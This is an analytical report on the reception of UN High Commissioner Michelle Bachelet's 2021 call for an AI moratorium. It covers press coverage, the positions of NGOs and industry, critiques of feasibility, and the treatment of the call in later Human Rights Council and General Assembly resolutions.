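# How states, industry and civil society received Michelle Bachelet's 2021 call for an AI moratorium

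## What Bachelet called for and how the press reported it

On 15 September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to halt the sale and use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. She also asked them to ban AI applications that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. She was concerned about software that police forces, welfare agencies, personnel departments and social media companies were already using to profile people, predict crime, screen job applicants, flag benefit fraud or recognise faces. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act, a law on many of the same uses, five months earlier, and many governments, companies and campaigners already held positions on the issue.

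Here, a moratorium means a temporary halt that ends once stated conditions are met, whereas a ban has no such conditions for ending. Bachelet called for a moratorium on some AI systems and a ban on others, and some press coverage conflated the two.

### An office that can only recommend

Bachelet, twice president of Chile, was High Commissioner from 2018 to 2022. The UN General Assembly created the post in December 1993 through its resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The resolution allows the High Commissioner to make recommendations to UN bodies, advise states that ask for help and hold a dialogue with any government. She must respect states' sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction, and the resolution gives her no power to bind states or companies.

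She depends on governments in other ways too. Broecker and Freedman (2022) report in *The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* that voluntary donations supplied more than 60% of the office's operating budget in 2019. They add that whenever a government agrees to let UN staff work in its country, a High Commissioner has a reason not to provoke it.

The call came out of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report on how AI affects the right to privacy. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, had asked Bachelet for the report and an expert seminar. Her staff at the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) held the seminar in May 2020 and, after a postponement, delivered the report for the Council's September 2021 session. The Council had asked for a study of the problem without specifying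 a remedy, so its request does not show that its members favoured a moratorium.

### The terms of the call

The ban appears in paragraph 59(c) of the report, and paragraph 45 explains what it should cover. Under human rights law, a state may intrude on privacy only if the intrusion has a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, is necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it, and is the least intrusive option available. In paragraph 45 the High Commissioner wrote that states will have to prohibit uses of AI whose effects fail such tests, along with uses that inherently discriminate. Her two examples were social scoring by governments, which means rating people on their behaviour, and any system that sorts people into clusters on grounds that anti-discrimination law forbids, such as race or sex. She did not list software meant to read emotions from faces as an example, although she wrote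 elsewhere in the report that it lacks a solid scientific basis.

Paragraph 59(c) also contains the general moratorium, which covers the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". It does not list the high-risk systems or define "adequate". Paragraph 45 helps somewhat by naming sectors that regulators should prioritise, among them policing, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care and education. But it also says that states should suspend potentially high-risk technology until they have ensured that its use "cannot violate human rights". A government could plausibly show that it has safeguards in place, but it could hardly show that a technology is incapable of violating anyone's rights. The report does not settle which standard applies.

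The most detailed part is paragraph 59(d), a separate moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces. Remote biometric recognition means identifying people at a distance by face, gait, voice or similar features. The burden of proof lies with the authorities that want to use it, and the halt lasts at least until they have

- demonstrated that they comply with privacy and data protection standards,
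- demonstrated that the technology has no significant accuracy problems and no discriminatory impacts, and
- implemented five recommendations that Bachelet had first made in June 2020.

Those five recommendations would require states to assess the human rights risks before deploying the technology and for as long as they use it, set up independent oversight, pass strict data protection laws, inform and consult the public about what they buy and how accurate it is, and make private suppliers do the same risk assessment.

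Bachelet's June 2020 recommendations were narrower. She had asked for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests, a month after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and while demonstrations were spreading through thousands of cities, as UN News recounted in *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*. She had also recommended that states never use the technology to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. In 2021 she widened the moratorium to all public space and every kind of remote biometric recognition. She did not make it a ban, though she welcomed "recent efforts to limit or ban" the real-time kind, in which cameras identify people as they pass.

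### The coverage

Press stories are good evidence of how widely Bachelet's call was reported and how it was described to readers, but they cannot show that governments or companies agreed with it, or that anyone changed a law or a product because of it.

News outlets in several countries reported Bachelet's call. An Associated Press (AP) story ran on an Irish site as Keaten and O'Brien's *UN urges moratorium on use of AI threatening human rights* and, in a fuller version, on an American stock-market site as AP's *UN urges moratorium on use of AI that imperils human rights* (2021). The Nation in Thailand ran the Washington Post's story as *U.N. pushed for moratorium on uses of artificial intelligence* (2021). Agence France-Presse (AFP), the American broadcaster NPR and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) also covered the call within a day or so. Some of this coverage was syndicated,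 and running AP copy, as the Irish site did, involves little independent judgement that the news matters.

Most of the quotations came from the OHCHR press release, which the New Zealand site Scoop published as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021). The release loosened the report's wording slightly, from "high risk" to "serious risk". *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021), from the UN's own news service, dropped the qualifier altogether. Its opening sentence has Bachelet asking states to halt the sale and use of AI systems until proper safeguards exist, with no mention of how risky those systems are. Read literally, that would halt the sale of even spam filters, because the report defines AI very broadly, as technologies that let computers complement or replace specific tasks otherwise performed by humans.

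NPR's opening has the same fault. Its story, which member station Michigan Public ran as *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights*, shares a sentence about the report's contents word for word with UN News, so the reporter probably worked from the UN's version. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, makes the same mistake in *UN Rights Chief Calls for Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It says Bachelet wants to halt "artificial intelligence systems, which she says pose a serious risk", and the comma makes the risk a property of all AI.

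NPR also mixed up two speeches. In July 2021 a consortium of news organisations had revealed that buyers of Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, had used it against journalists, activists and politicians. On 14 September, the day before the AI report came out, Bachelet spoke about Pegasus to a Council of Europe committee and called for a different moratorium, on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology. Her remark about an "unprecedented level of surveillance" comes from that speech, which is printed in full in The Wire's *Spyware Like Pegasus Is 'Incompatible With Human Rights'*. UN News correctly dated the remark to 14 September, but NPR placed it among her comments on AI, as though she had been describing AI systems in general. NPR also said she had suggested that AI's harms outweigh its benefits. She did not compare the two in the press release, where she called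 AI's power to serve people "undeniable" and asked for guardrails.

AP, AFP and DW all mentioned facial recognition at or near the top of their stories. AP's first sentence singled out face-scanning systems that track people in public, and AFP's *UN urges moratorium on AI tech that threatens rights* (2021) referred to "systems like facial recognition technology" in its opening. The Post began more generally, with technology outpacing human rights standards. The emphasis on faces is understandable because the biometric moratorium is the report's most concrete proposal. But only four of the report's 61 numbered paragraphs deal mainly with biometrics, and the stories gave comparatively little space to hiring software or the ranking of social media posts.

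AP and the Post correctly reported that Bachelet had not sought an outright ban on facial recognition, but both described the moratorium too narrowly. They reported a halt to real-time recognition, whereas paragraph 59(d) covers remote biometric recognition in public spaces without that limit, so it could also cover later searches of recorded footage. The Nation's version of the Post story also has the halt lasting until "rights provisions can be agreed upon". The report does not require such an agreement; it requires each state's authorities to show that their own systems meet its standards.

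Some headlines elsewhere overstated the call instead. The Daily Dot, an American site about internet culture, ran Wyrich's *UN calls for immediate halt to use of facial recognition*, which omits both the restriction to public spaces and the conditions for lifting the halt. ABC News ran Thorbecke's *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (2021), but the headline continued "until safeguards are set up", which makes the ban a moratorium. Thorbecke's article gives the terms accurately, and Wyrich's opening sentence is close to the press release.

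DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021), which credits AP and AFP, is the least reliable of the five accounts. It says the UN singled out systems that "use facial recognition to rank people based on behavior". This conflates government social scoring, which Bachelet wanted banned, with facial recognition, for which she wanted a conditional halt. The article also changes her "catastrophic effects" to "catastrophic events" and says she spoke at a press conference, although the OHCHR notice in Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had announced two of her officials, Peggy Hicks and Tim Engelhardt, as the speakers.

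AP and the Post also named countries. Both said the report named none, but both cited China's surveillance of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. The Post also cited Myanmar, where the military junta was using a camera system from the Chinese company Huawei, and Buenos Aires, where facial recognition in the subway drew on published data that included child suspects. AFP and DW named no country. Paragraph 31 of the report does mention the Netherlands, where a court had stopped a digital system for detecting welfare fraud. But Bachelet accused no government of abusing facial recognition, and her officials told AP that naming countries was outside their mandate and could be counterproductive. The dependence that Broecker and Freedman describe makes the second reason plausible, since China had repeatedly declined to let Bachelet visit Xinjiang on terms she could accept. Hicks spoke of concerns "in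 the Chinese context, as in other contexts" and pointed to court cases in the United States and Australia. A reader of AP or the Post could easily have thought the call was aimed mainly at China, though neither Bachelet nor Hicks had said so.

Two outlets confused OHCHR with the Human Rights Council, an error that bears more directly on how governments received the call. The Post attributed the report to the Council, and NPR gave Engelhardt's employer as "UNHRC", an abbreviation for the Council. OHCHR wrote the report and employed Engelhardt. If the Council had written it, 47 governments would have been involved in recommending a moratorium. AFP correctly reported that the Council had requested the report.

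None of the five stories quotes a government official responding to Bachelet. AFP and DW quoted only her and the report, while NPR also quoted Engelhardt, who called the situation "dire". The Post included a comment from Huawei, but it was about the company's "Uyghur alarms", which the paper had reported on the year before. Huawei had tested software to alert police when a camera spotted a member of the Uyghur minority. AP quoted the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, Margrethe Vestager, but they were speaking at a virtual conference in June, three months before Bachelet's call. Both sounded sympathetic, and Vestager suggested that democracies should rule out social scoring and blanket biometric identification in public. Their remarks show that some Western officials already partly favoured what Bachelet would ask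 for. The lack of government replies proves little, since these reporters filed within a day or so and governments rarely answer a UN report that fast. Fight for the Future, an advocacy group that campaigns against facial recognition, did have a statement ready for both Wyrich and Thorbecke.

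## Responses from human rights groups, technology companies and critics of its feasibility

Fight for the Future agreed with Bachelet on the day of her call but went well beyond her. The group's director, Evan Greer, told Wyrich that it wanted an immediate worldwide moratorium on selling facial recognition surveillance and other harmful AI, and described this as the UN report's conclusion. But Greer also compared the technology to nuclear and biological weapons and said it "cannot be effectively regulated, it must be banned". On that view, no safeguard could ever justify ending the moratorium. Several of the largest human rights groups had taken the same view of facial recognition in public places before Bachelet spoke.

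Public statements are good evidence of what an organisation wanted but much weaker evidence that Bachelet changed anyone's mind, because most of the groups that welcomed her call had wanted something similar for years.

### Groups that answered directly

The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), an association of judges and lawyers, responded in a speech to the Human Rights Council, published as *UN: ICJ supports ban on non-human rights compliant AI apps*. It welcomed Bachelet's calls for a ban on AI that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition. It did not mention the general moratorium on high-risk systems, the most sweeping part of her call. The omission may mean little, since the speech gave AI a single sentence and was otherwise about counter-terrorism and states' attacks on the UN's independent experts.

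The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of groups that work on internet rights, welcomed all three measures in its review of the Council's autumn session. In its summary of the report, APC wrote that Bachelet urged a moratorium on "the sale and use of AI" and, like UN News, mistakenly left out any mention of risk. Its endorsement later in the review includes the words "high risk", so APC probably did not want to halt all AI.

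On 11 October 2021 APC and the ICJ joined twelve other organisations, including ARTICLE 19 and CIVICUS, in a statement on the session, which appears in the Human Rights Defenders blog's *48th session of the Human Rights Council* (2021). They wanted the Council's future privacy resolutions to seek a ban on any technology that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights obligations". That is almost the wording of Bachelet's paragraph 59(c), so her phrase had probably caught on. However, they asked for a moratorium on privately made surveillance tools such as Pegasus, not on high-risk AI.

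The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, published a notice titled *UN Calls for Moratorium on Harmful AI* on the day of Bachelet's call. It quotes the passages on the ban and the general moratorium in full and adds that EPIC "has long advocated" data protection law, AI regulation and moratoriums on particularly dangerous tools. EPIC clearly approved of the call but did not formally endorse it, and mainly stressed that it already held these positions.

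Some campaigners who agreed with the report had also contributed to it. Before Bachelet's staff finished it, Privacy International sent them a submission about facial recognition, social media monitoring, and the use of AI in welfare and border control, all of which the report covers. Civil society groups may therefore have agreed with Bachelet as much because they had influenced her report as because it persuaded them.

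Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) restated Bachelet's terms almost word for word and said that her report reflected many of civil society's concerns. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, was then drafting a binding convention on AI and human rights. Amnesty cited Bachelet in support of explicit bans on practices including public facial recognition, predictive policing and emotion recognition. She had not asked for a ban on any of those three by name, and on public facial recognition Amnesty was using her call for a moratorium to argue for a ban. The citation is good evidence that campaigners still found her call useful two and a half years later, although Amnesty had wanted those bans anyway.

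### A pause or a permanent ban

Access Now, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch do not appear to have issued statements on Bachelet's call in September 2021. This is a little surprising, because Access Now campaigns for digital rights and the other two are among the best-known human rights organisations in the world. The Washington Post story in The Nation used examples from Myanmar and Buenos Aires that came from Human Rights Watch's earlier work, and it mentioned an Amnesty campaign against facial recognition in New York, but it quoted neither group on Bachelet.

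In October, Amnesty International's *Assessment of Key Outcomes of the 48th Session* (2021) supported the High Commissioner's separate call for a moratorium on surveillance technology. Amnesty also asked states to accept that facial recognition used to identify people is mass surveillance and therefore incompatible with human rights law, which means a temporary pause would not be enough. The following spring, Access Now's *Digital Rights At The U.N. HRC 49 And Beyond* (2022) backed a halt to spyware and discussed biometrics at some length, again without mentioning the AI call. Spyware probably took up so much of these groups' attention at the UN because the Pegasus revelations were recent and had named victims.

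All three had made a stronger demand in June 2021. With three other organisations, they drafted Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021), which more than 170 groups signed. It called for a permanent ban on uses of facial and remote biometric recognition that enable mass surveillance or single out minorities and dissidents in places open to the public. Amnesty International said the drafters wanted to help groups around the world "move from a moratorium towards a ban". Some of the movement had been more flexible a year earlier. Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020), issued that July, asked states to stop technologies that were highly likely to have racially unequal effects, through either "a ban or moratorium".

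The signatories of the 2021 letter conceded that a moratorium would stop deployment for a while and give people time to collect evidence and debate the matter, but they thought they already knew what the evidence would show. They agreed with the common criticism that facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, but argued that correcting those errors would only produce a better instrument of surveillance. Developers would still have gathered the faces in their databases mostly without consent, and people who know that a camera can identify them may stay away from a protest. The signatories also did not believe that any oversight could prevent abuse, since authorities who own such a system tend to find further uses for it.

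The letter's signatories disagree with Bachelet about more than how long to wait. Her conditions partly treat the harm as a result of the technology failing, whereas the signatories think the main harm occurs when it works. A police force with an extremely accurate and unbiased system would meet her conditions on accuracy and discrimination, but by the letter's reasoning it would be more dangerous than one with a flawed system.

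Her privacy condition brings the moratorium closer to the ban that the signatories wanted. A strict court might decide that scanning every passer-by can never be proportionate, which would make the moratorium permanent. But the signatories wanted a ban because, under a moratorium, a government could still argue that such scanning is proportionate, and might win.

To support a permanent ban, the signatories cited wrongful arrests in the United States, Argentina and Brazil and the surveillance of protesters or minorities in more than a dozen countries. These examples show that abuse is common under weak rules, but not that it would continue under strong ones. The signatories also claimed that no safeguards could "fully eliminate" the threat, a standard few technologies would meet. They asserted that the harms will always vastly outweigh any gain in public security, but did not try to measure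 this. Human rights law usually asks whether a particular use is necessary and proportionate, whereas a permanent ban would rule out every use in advance, even a court-ordered search for an abducted child. A pause, however, depends on governments judging their own systems honestly, and the letter's examples give little reason to trust them to do so.

The two demands also differ in scope. The signatories wanted to stop private use in shops, stadiums and workplaces, while Bachelet's biometric moratorium sets conditions for "the authorities responsible" to meet. But her call covered far more than biometrics. The letter's demand would not help someone whom a program wrongly accuses of benefit fraud, unless the program uses biometric data.

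The signatories had specifically asked OHCHR to "step up and condemn" the use of these technologies to watch communities. Bachelet's report, published three months later, partly met that request. At most, the letter encouraged her to extend a position she already held, since her staff had held their expert seminar more than a year before it and she had proposed a narrower moratorium in June 2020.

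Her call did not persuade these organisations to settle for a pause either. In 2025 ARTICLE 19 still asked states, in *UN progress at the 58th session of the Human Rights Council*, for an immediate ban on the untargeted use of biometric technologies in public. Access Now used language closer to Bachelet's at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its *Oral Statement* (2026) called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights or the laws of war, but did not refer to her.

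### Companies and trade associations

No technology company appears to have replied to Bachelet in public. *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, includes no company response. *UN AI moratorium request mirrors growing global unease over the technology*, from the market research firm eMarketer, predicted that companies such as Clearview AI, a facial recognition supplier, would complain that such restrictions hold back American innovation, but it did not quote Clearview. Companies had little reason to argue with the UN over a recommendation to governments that might never become law.

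Industry associations did oppose a moratorium when Congress was considering one. On 26 May 2021 the Security Industry Association (SIA), which represents makers of security equipment, wrote to President Biden with the US Chamber of Commerce and other associations, as described in SIA's *Coalition White House Letter Opposing a Blanket Moratorium on Facial Recognition*. They objected to blanket moratoriums and proposed keeping the technology in use with technical safeguards and policy measures. They were opposing a bill from Senator Edward Markey and other members of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *SIA sees trust in supporting role for avoiding biometric moratorium*. The bill would have stopped federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit approval in law, and would have withheld public safety grants from states and cities that used it.

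The letter came almost four months before Bachelet's call, but it is the best available evidence of how these associations would have responded to it. They accepted that facial recognition needs rules, but they did not accept the central idea of her moratorium, that use of the technology should stop until those rules exist.

The biggest companies seemed more accommodating. AP reported that Microsoft and other American technology giants had backed efforts to limit the riskiest uses of AI and hoped to guide the rules. But AP quoted none of them, and its summary of their general position does not show that any of them supported a moratorium.

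Microsoft also had a financial connection to Bachelet's office, OHCHR. In 2017 it agreed a five-year partnership with the office and a $5 million grant, which Microsoft's *Technology for human rights* (2017) called unprecedented for a private-sector organisation. The five years had not ended when Bachelet made her call, but Peggy Hicks of OHCHR told AP that the report was funded from the office's regular budget. The grant is a fair reason to check the report for leniency towards Microsoft, but there is little sign of it in a report that asks governments to halt the sale of high-risk AI.

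Three technology companies had restricted their sales of facial recognition before Bachelet's call. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that the company opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM also stopped offering its own facial recognition products. Amazon and Microsoft followed within days, according to Information Age's *Tech giants halt AI sales to police*, and said they would not supply the technology to police departments until better regulation existed. (eMarketer wrongly reports that Amazon acted first.) By September 2021, Amazon had extended its pause indefinitely. It is unclear whether all three policies remain in force in their original form.

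The Amazon and Microsoft pauses resembled what Bachelet later asked for because they made sales depend on safeguards that did not yet exist. But they applied only to police customers, and the companies could end them at any time. They also began fifteen months before her call, so they are not evidence of her influence, though they do show that some companies already accepted the idea of a conditional halt.

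### Whether the moratorium could work

The simplest objection is that the High Commissioner's call is not legally binding. *UN Calls Out AI*, an article in The Batch, the AI newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted that strong, well-supported statements can bring public pressure, but concluded that "finger-wagging reports are no substitute for concrete legal limits". The article misattributed the report to the Human Rights Council and mistook the conditional halt on real-time biometric identification for a ban.

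The Batch's complaint about enforcement is correct, but Bachelet was asking governments for concrete legal limits, because only they can prohibit or suspend the sale of a product. The Batch was in effect criticising her for not passing laws that she has no power to pass. Its remaining valid point is that a government could ignore her with almost no consequences.

A more serious problem is that the call gives no agreed measure of "high risk" or "adequate safeguards" and names no one to judge them. No prominent critic seems to have raised this objection against Bachelet in 2021, so the argument here is mostly this report's own analysis. CyberScoop's *UN calls for human rights safeguards on artificial intelligence* came close to it by noting that the UN had not listed specific tools to ban, though it overlooked her example of social scoring. Amnesty International raised almost the same objection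 in 2024 to the Council of Europe's draft convention. It asked who would define "significantly affecting human rights", and complained that each state could decide for itself whether a use of AI called for a moratorium or a ban. Amnesty did not direct this criticism at Bachelet's call, but it applies there too, because a police ministry that had just bought a system would have a say in whether that system was high-risk.

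In Bachelet's defence, she told UN News that legal requirements should become stricter as the risk to human rights rises, so she did not propose a single threshold. Her report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, also says when a use of AI should be abandoned. Governments and companies should look for harms throughout a system's life and drop any use they find incompatible with human rights if they have no meaningful way to mitigate the harm.

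Courts can apply such standards, as in Computer Weekly's example of South Wales Police, who used facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found this use unlawful, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the software might discriminate. NEC had declined to release the details needed to test it, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges accepted that NEC might have had good commercial reasons, but held that the police still had to meet their own legal duty. Bachelet's biometric moratorium would place a similar burden on the authorities.

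The Welsh case gives her much less support for the general moratorium, because it depended on an existing British equality duty and concerned one identifiable system. "Adequate safeguards" for hiring software or for a program that ranks patients could mean almost anything, and a country without such a duty or an independent court would have no obvious way to decide what the phrase requires. This is the most damaging objection to the moratorium's feasibility, and Bachelet's report does not really answer it.

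The remaining objection is that a blanket pause gives up useful applications along with harmful ones. No named critic appears to have made it against Bachelet's call, although the trade associations had made a similar argument about facial recognition. Hicks addressed the concern when she presented the report, saying, "This is not about not having AI". She told AP that the aim was to have AI "done the right way" in areas critical to human rights. The general moratorium covers only the sale and use of high-risk systems, so researchers could keep developing and testing them. The report also recommends that governments use AI to advance economic and social rights, as APC noted.

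That reply covers spam filters and translation software but not systems that are both risky and valuable. Health care, one of the sectors Bachelet wanted regulators to prioritise, is likely to have many of these. If a hospital has to suspend a diagnostic program that misses some cancers but finds others that doctors overlook, some patients will be worse off, and the terms of the moratorium do not require governments to consider them.

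Biometric Update credits facial recognition with identifying people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, clearing innocent suspects and helping victims of human trafficking, but notes that it has also falsely implicated people. Bachelet's biometric moratorium has no exception for such cases and could have blocked some of them, since its wording can cover later searches of footage from public places. The loss would depend mainly on how quickly authorities could prove that their systems meet her conditions, and she set no timetable for that.

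## How governments treated the call in United Nations resolutions

Governments responded to Bachelet's call collectively, through resolutions of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote. In October 2021 the Council adopted neither the ban nor the moratoriums she had proposed. By December 2023 the General Assembly had accepted softened versions of the ban and the general moratorium, in a sentence worded much like hers. Neither body took up her proposed moratorium on remote biometric recognition in its main resolutions on privacy and AI between 2021 and 2024.

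A resolution of this kind is good evidence of what governments would jointly accept. Its sponsors negotiate the draft with other delegations and usually try to have it adopted without a vote. Because any delegation can demand a vote, sponsors tend to remove whatever might provoke one. In a United Nations transcript from November 2025, Malawi's delegate says that where delegations could not agree on a resolution on albinism, the sponsors "withdrew our own proposals and reverted to previously agreed language".

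The same process hides who objected, since the final text doesn't show which proposals were deleted or which governments wanted them deleted. Delegations can put an objection on the record afterwards, as China did at the same November meeting when it dissociated itself from one paragraph of another resolution because it contained the term "human rights defenders". But they don't have to, and a government that has already had a moratorium removed from the text in private has little reason to.

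### The Council's first response

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, without a vote on 7 October 2021, three weeks after Bachelet's call. Brazil and Germany led the work on the resolution. The Council welcomed her office's work on privacy but only noted its reports "with interest". In UN drafting, noting a report expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and adding "with interest" is only slightly more positive.

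The Council agreed with much of her assessment of the risks. It recognised that AI used to identify, track, profile or score people can pose serious risks to privacy. It was also concerned that some predictive algorithms are likely to discriminate, and that facial recognition reportedly makes more mistakes with women and non-white people. It added that privacy concerns "should not be dismissed as a barrier to innovation". The resolution includes many of her milder recommendations, but none that would have required governments to halt anything.

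| Issue | Bachelet's recommendation to states | Resolution 48/4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Ban it expressly | No equivalent |
| High-risk AI | Suspend sale and use until adequate safeguards exist | Reduce the risks through regulation, human oversight and checks for harm |
| Remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Suspend use until the authorities meet set conditions | Ensure that biometric technologies "do not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" |
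| Checks for human rights harms | Carry them out throughout a system's life | Encourages the same |
| Trade in surveillance technology | Adopt robust export controls | Regulate sale, transfer, use and export |

In the biometric provision, the Council was largely asking governments to obey an existing rule. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, already prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. A government that believed its cameras were lawful could keep using them, whereas Bachelet's moratorium would have required it to switch them off until it had proved they were. The Council's wording is broader than hers in one respect, because it expressly covers private as well as public users of the technology.

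The Council came closest to a moratorium in paragraph 6(k), where it called on states to refrain from using surveillance technologies in ways that break human rights law. This restricts how governments may use these technologies but does not take any of them out of use.

The absence of a ban and moratoriums from the resolution is not good evidence that states considered and rejected them. Delegations had probably begun drafting before Bachelet published her report, and three weeks is very little time to win support for something so ambitious. The resolution does not show whether anyone proposed a moratorium.

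### The ban returns in softer words

In a joint statement on the Council's October 2021 session, fourteen organisations asked it to include a ban like Bachelet's in future privacy resolutions. Two years later, the Council had only partly met that request.

In July 2023 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), again without a vote. The Council stressed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but it did so in the preamble, the introductory part of a resolution, which calls for no action, and it did not identify the applications. That October, in resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), it put a similar idea in a numbered paragraph but worded it more tentatively, acknowledging only that some applications "may not be compatible" with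 human rights law.

The July text disappointed Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that had sent written comments to the negotiators and followed the talks. Its *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) criticised the text for not recommending that AI incompatible with human rights law be halted or banned. The organisation had argued for such a recommendation, as had ARTICLE 19, and pointed out that it would have reflected OHCHR's 2021 report. It described the line about unacceptable risk as a weakened compromise.

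This is much better evidence of resistance than the lack of any mention in resolution 48/4, because it shows that campaigners had put the idea to governments and failed to get it into the text. Global Partners Digital named the six sponsors (Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea) but not the governments that had resisted. It also slightly misread the result, treating behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as the Council's examples of unacceptable risk. The Council had listed them among uses that carry "serious risks" without appropriate safeguards. The phrase "unacceptable risk" may not have come from Bachelet, since the European Commission was already using it for the practices that its AI Act would prohibit.

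Global Partners Digital also regretted that the Council had not said more explicitly that safeguards must be in place before anyone releases or uses an AI system. That principle is behind Bachelet's general moratorium, so neither of her main ideas had made much progress in Geneva by the summer of 2023.

The call fared much better at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 19 December 2023 all member states adopted the Assembly's resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). The Assembly's records show that it passed without a vote. Paragraph 20(b) calls on states and, where applicable, others "to refrain from or cease the use of" two kinds of AI: applications that it describes as "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and those that create "undue risks" for people's rights. This applies "unless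 and until the adequate safeguards" are in place.

The General Assembly's text is very close to paragraph 59(c) of Bachelet's report, which called for a ban on AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance" with international human rights law, and for moratoriums on "high risk" systems "unless and until" adequate safeguards were in place. The Assembly kept her two categories, their order and most of her wording. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the drafters most likely worked from her report or from proposals by campaigners who had quoted it. This makes the text the best evidence that her call influenced what governments agreed at the UN.

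Bachelet wanted governments to impose prohibitions that would bind companies and police forces. The General Assembly instead asked governments and others to voluntarily refrain from using such AI systems. It also left out sales, so a company could go on selling a system that the Assembly says nobody should use.

The change from "high" to "undue" is less obvious but probably just as important. Whether a risk is undue depends on the system's benefits as well as the size of the risk. The new wording partly answers the objection that a moratorium would stop hospitals from using a valuable but imperfect diagnostic program. It also makes it easy for a police ministry to admit that a system is dangerous but argue that the danger is justified.

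The Assembly's sentence is also muddled. Grammatically, its condition about safeguards covers both kinds of application, but safeguards cannot fix an application that is impossible to operate lawfully. Bachelet had attached the condition only to her moratoriums, so the Assembly's wording, read literally, turns her ban into a second moratorium.

### What happened to the moratorium

In March 2024 the Assembly used the formula again in resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general. The United States led the negotiations, and IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that more than 120 states backed the text, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The UN General Assembly's draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains the call to "refrain from or cease" using the same two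 kinds of AI, which UN News (2024) quoted from the adopted version. Civil society groups strongly commended the call in a joint statement published by ARTICLE 19.

This time the sponsors left out "unless and until". Read literally, the text is stricter than December's because it sets no condition for resuming use. The omission probably changes little in practice, since a government can say that adequate safeguards have made a risk no longer undue. The resolution is also mainly about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries, and its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI covers only non-military systems.

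The condition reappeared in December 2024 in General Assembly resolution 79/175, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024). This time the Assembly only "encourages" states to refrain from or cease using such AI, whereas it had previously called on them to do so. The resolution cites Bachelet's 2021 report in a footnote and notes her office's reports "with interest", as the Council had three years before.

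Governments accepted the general idea of both the ban and the moratorium but avoided both words. They left aside Bachelet's most specific proposal, the moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces.

In resolutions on biometric surveillance, governments asked for lawful use and expressed concern, but they did not ask for a halt. In resolution 54/21, the Human Rights Council repeated its 2021 request that states prevent arbitrary or unlawful biometric surveillance. It also expressed "serious concerns" about whether identifying people at a distance is proportionate, given how intrusive such systems are and how many people they affect. This partly resembles the 2021 open letter's argument for a permanent ban, because those concerns would remain even if the systems worked perfectly. When the General Assembly repeated the sentence in December 2024, it limited the concern to systems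 "used without proper and specific safeguards". That is closer to Bachelet's reasoning, but the Assembly did not adopt her conclusion that the authorities should stop using the systems in the meantime.

In its annotation *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age*, Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project welcomed the Human Rights Council's language on biometric surveillance as stronger than before and argued that future resolutions should ban emotion recognition. The Council had, however, become less explicit about emotion recognition. In 2021 it included "facial and emotional recognition" among the technologies affecting human rights, but the corresponding paragraph in 2023 mentions only facial recognition.

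The Council adopted something like Bachelet's sequence for digital and biometric identity schemes, such as national ID cards linked to fingerprints. In 2021 it asked states to run these schemes "with" appropriate safeguards in place. In 2023 it asked states to design, implement and operate them "after" the safeguards are in place. Like a moratorium, the 2023 wording puts safeguards before use, but it doesn't cover the cameras that Bachelet wanted to suspend.

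### The votes of 2025

Governments voted on the successor to resolution 78/213 two years later. On 18 November 2025, the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human rights matters, adopted the new text by 169 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 18 December by 174 votes to 3, again with 4 abstentions, according to the United Nations' meeting transcript, *General Assembly* (2025). ISHR, a human rights organisation based in Geneva, welcomed the resolution and noted that governments had adopted earlier versions by consensus.

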